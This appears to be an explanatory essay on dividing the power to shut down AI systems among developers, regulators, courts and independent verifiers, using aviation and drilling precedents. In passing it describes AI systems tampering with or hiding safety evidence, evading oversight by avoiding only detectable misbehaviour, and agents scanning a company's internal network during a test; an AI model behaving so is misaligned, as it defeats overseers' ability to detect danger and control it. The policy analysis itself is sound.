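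California's plan starts earlier than the federal bill's process. A verifier who has already tested a model and its shutdown plan can tell the state within hours whether an alarm is plausible. The federal bill would give a company up to 15 days to report an incident, and the government could inspect after giving an order. But under California's plan, a state order to a company that serves the whole world could cut off users in places that had no say in it, much as the federal order did in June.

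### Who should hold the power

**The developer** has the best information, knows which milder measures are available, and can act at the next request. Companies sometimes hold back without an order. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, though development continued. But a developer would be judging its own system, and it loses money by stopping. Its evidence may also become less reliable. In its safety policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments while being able to hide evidence, and calls for very high standards of proof in response. Perez replies that a high standard does not help much if the system can tamper with the evidence.

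**A regulator** has less to lose from a shutdown. The usual model is aviation. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. Planes already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again.

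The 737 MAX also shows that a regulator can be slow. China grounded the plane on March 11, Europe on March 12 and the FAA, Boeing's home regulator, on March 13. It helped that several regulators could act independently. Aviation authorities can draw on airlines' engineers and independent crash investigators, whereas AI regulators still depend largely on what the developer tells them.

**A court** is independent of both the company and the government, and it can demand reasons. But it can act only after someone brings a case, and it has no facilities for testing a system itself. Courts are better at reviewing a shutdown order than at issuing one, and even their reviews can have limited effect. When the US government suspended deepwater drilling in 2010, a judge blocked the suspension because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew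 the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the government in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that decision because his ruling had covered only the first order.

**An independent verifier** could supply evidence that comes from neither the developer nor the government, which the other three lack. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI made the same commitment. A verifier could confirm that a danger is real and that a repair works. It would be poorly suited to ordering a shutdown, because voters cannot remove it and it may depend on the company for access or income.

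The power to shut down a system can be divided among a verifier that reports the danger, a regulator that orders the stop, a developer that carries it out, and a court that reviews the decision. In urgent cases the developer should not wait for the other three, and a regulator may have to act before the verifier has finished. There is a precedent in US environmental law, where the federal regulator normally has to sue but may issue its own order for up to 60 days if there is no time.

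### Stopping for the wrong reason and stopping too late

A government that can switch off a product used by hundreds of millions of people can use that power to punish a critic or help a favoured competitor. The June order shows why people worry about this. The government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much of the order was caution and how much was pressure.

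Supporters of a statute can answer that no such statute existed in June and Anthropic lost both models anyway. Officials used export controls, an older power that imposed no duty to act proportionately or publish reasons. A specific law could add those duties. This answer is good but incomplete, because a new law would leave export controls in place unless lawmakers limited them too, and officials who found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to the older power.

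Review after the fact also gives little protection. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and an appeals court could easily take longer to decide. Perez therefore proposes putting limits in the order itself. The order would have to identify the activity to stop, give reasons, avoid disrupting other users, and state what would allow a restart and who may certify it. It would also expire after a short time unless the government showed again that it was necessary.

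If shutdown orders expire, a regulator can more easily act on weak evidence at first. In the earlier example, a stop costs $5 million a day and could prevent a $2 billion harm. A one-day stop is worth its cost if the chance of that harm is above 0.25%. For a 19-day stop the chance has to be above 4.75%, and for a 60-day stop, above 15%. So a regulator could reasonably order a one-day stop on a credible report but need much better evidence to extend it. A hostile government could still renew the order repeatedly, but it would have to give new reasons each time, and a court could compare them.

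The opposite danger is that the evidence arrives only after the harm. The 737 MAX kept flying until a second crash, and the federal bill's threshold of ten deaths can also be met only after people have died, although its other triggers don't require deaths. Perez cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that a very capable system may recognise which misbehaviour people would detect and avoid only that. Fewer warning signs could then mean that the danger has become harder to see.

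This argument is plausible, but it is a risky basis for a shutdown order. If both the presence and the absence of warning signs justify a stop, no evidence could count against one. The argument better supports collecting evidence that the system cannot influence, such as outside tests or logs on machines it can't reach. Only two of the triggers in Perez's survey are based on danger and do not depend on the company's own judgment: Korea's imminent-harm trigger, and a temporary Vietnamese rule that applies when the authority decides that an older system could cause serious harm.

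People with clear authority and good evidence may still not act. Airline pilots must break off a landing if the approach is unstable, and they have the instruments and controls they need, but a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez found that they break off only about 3% of such approaches. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in June, when they saw agents scanning the company's internal network and let the test continue.
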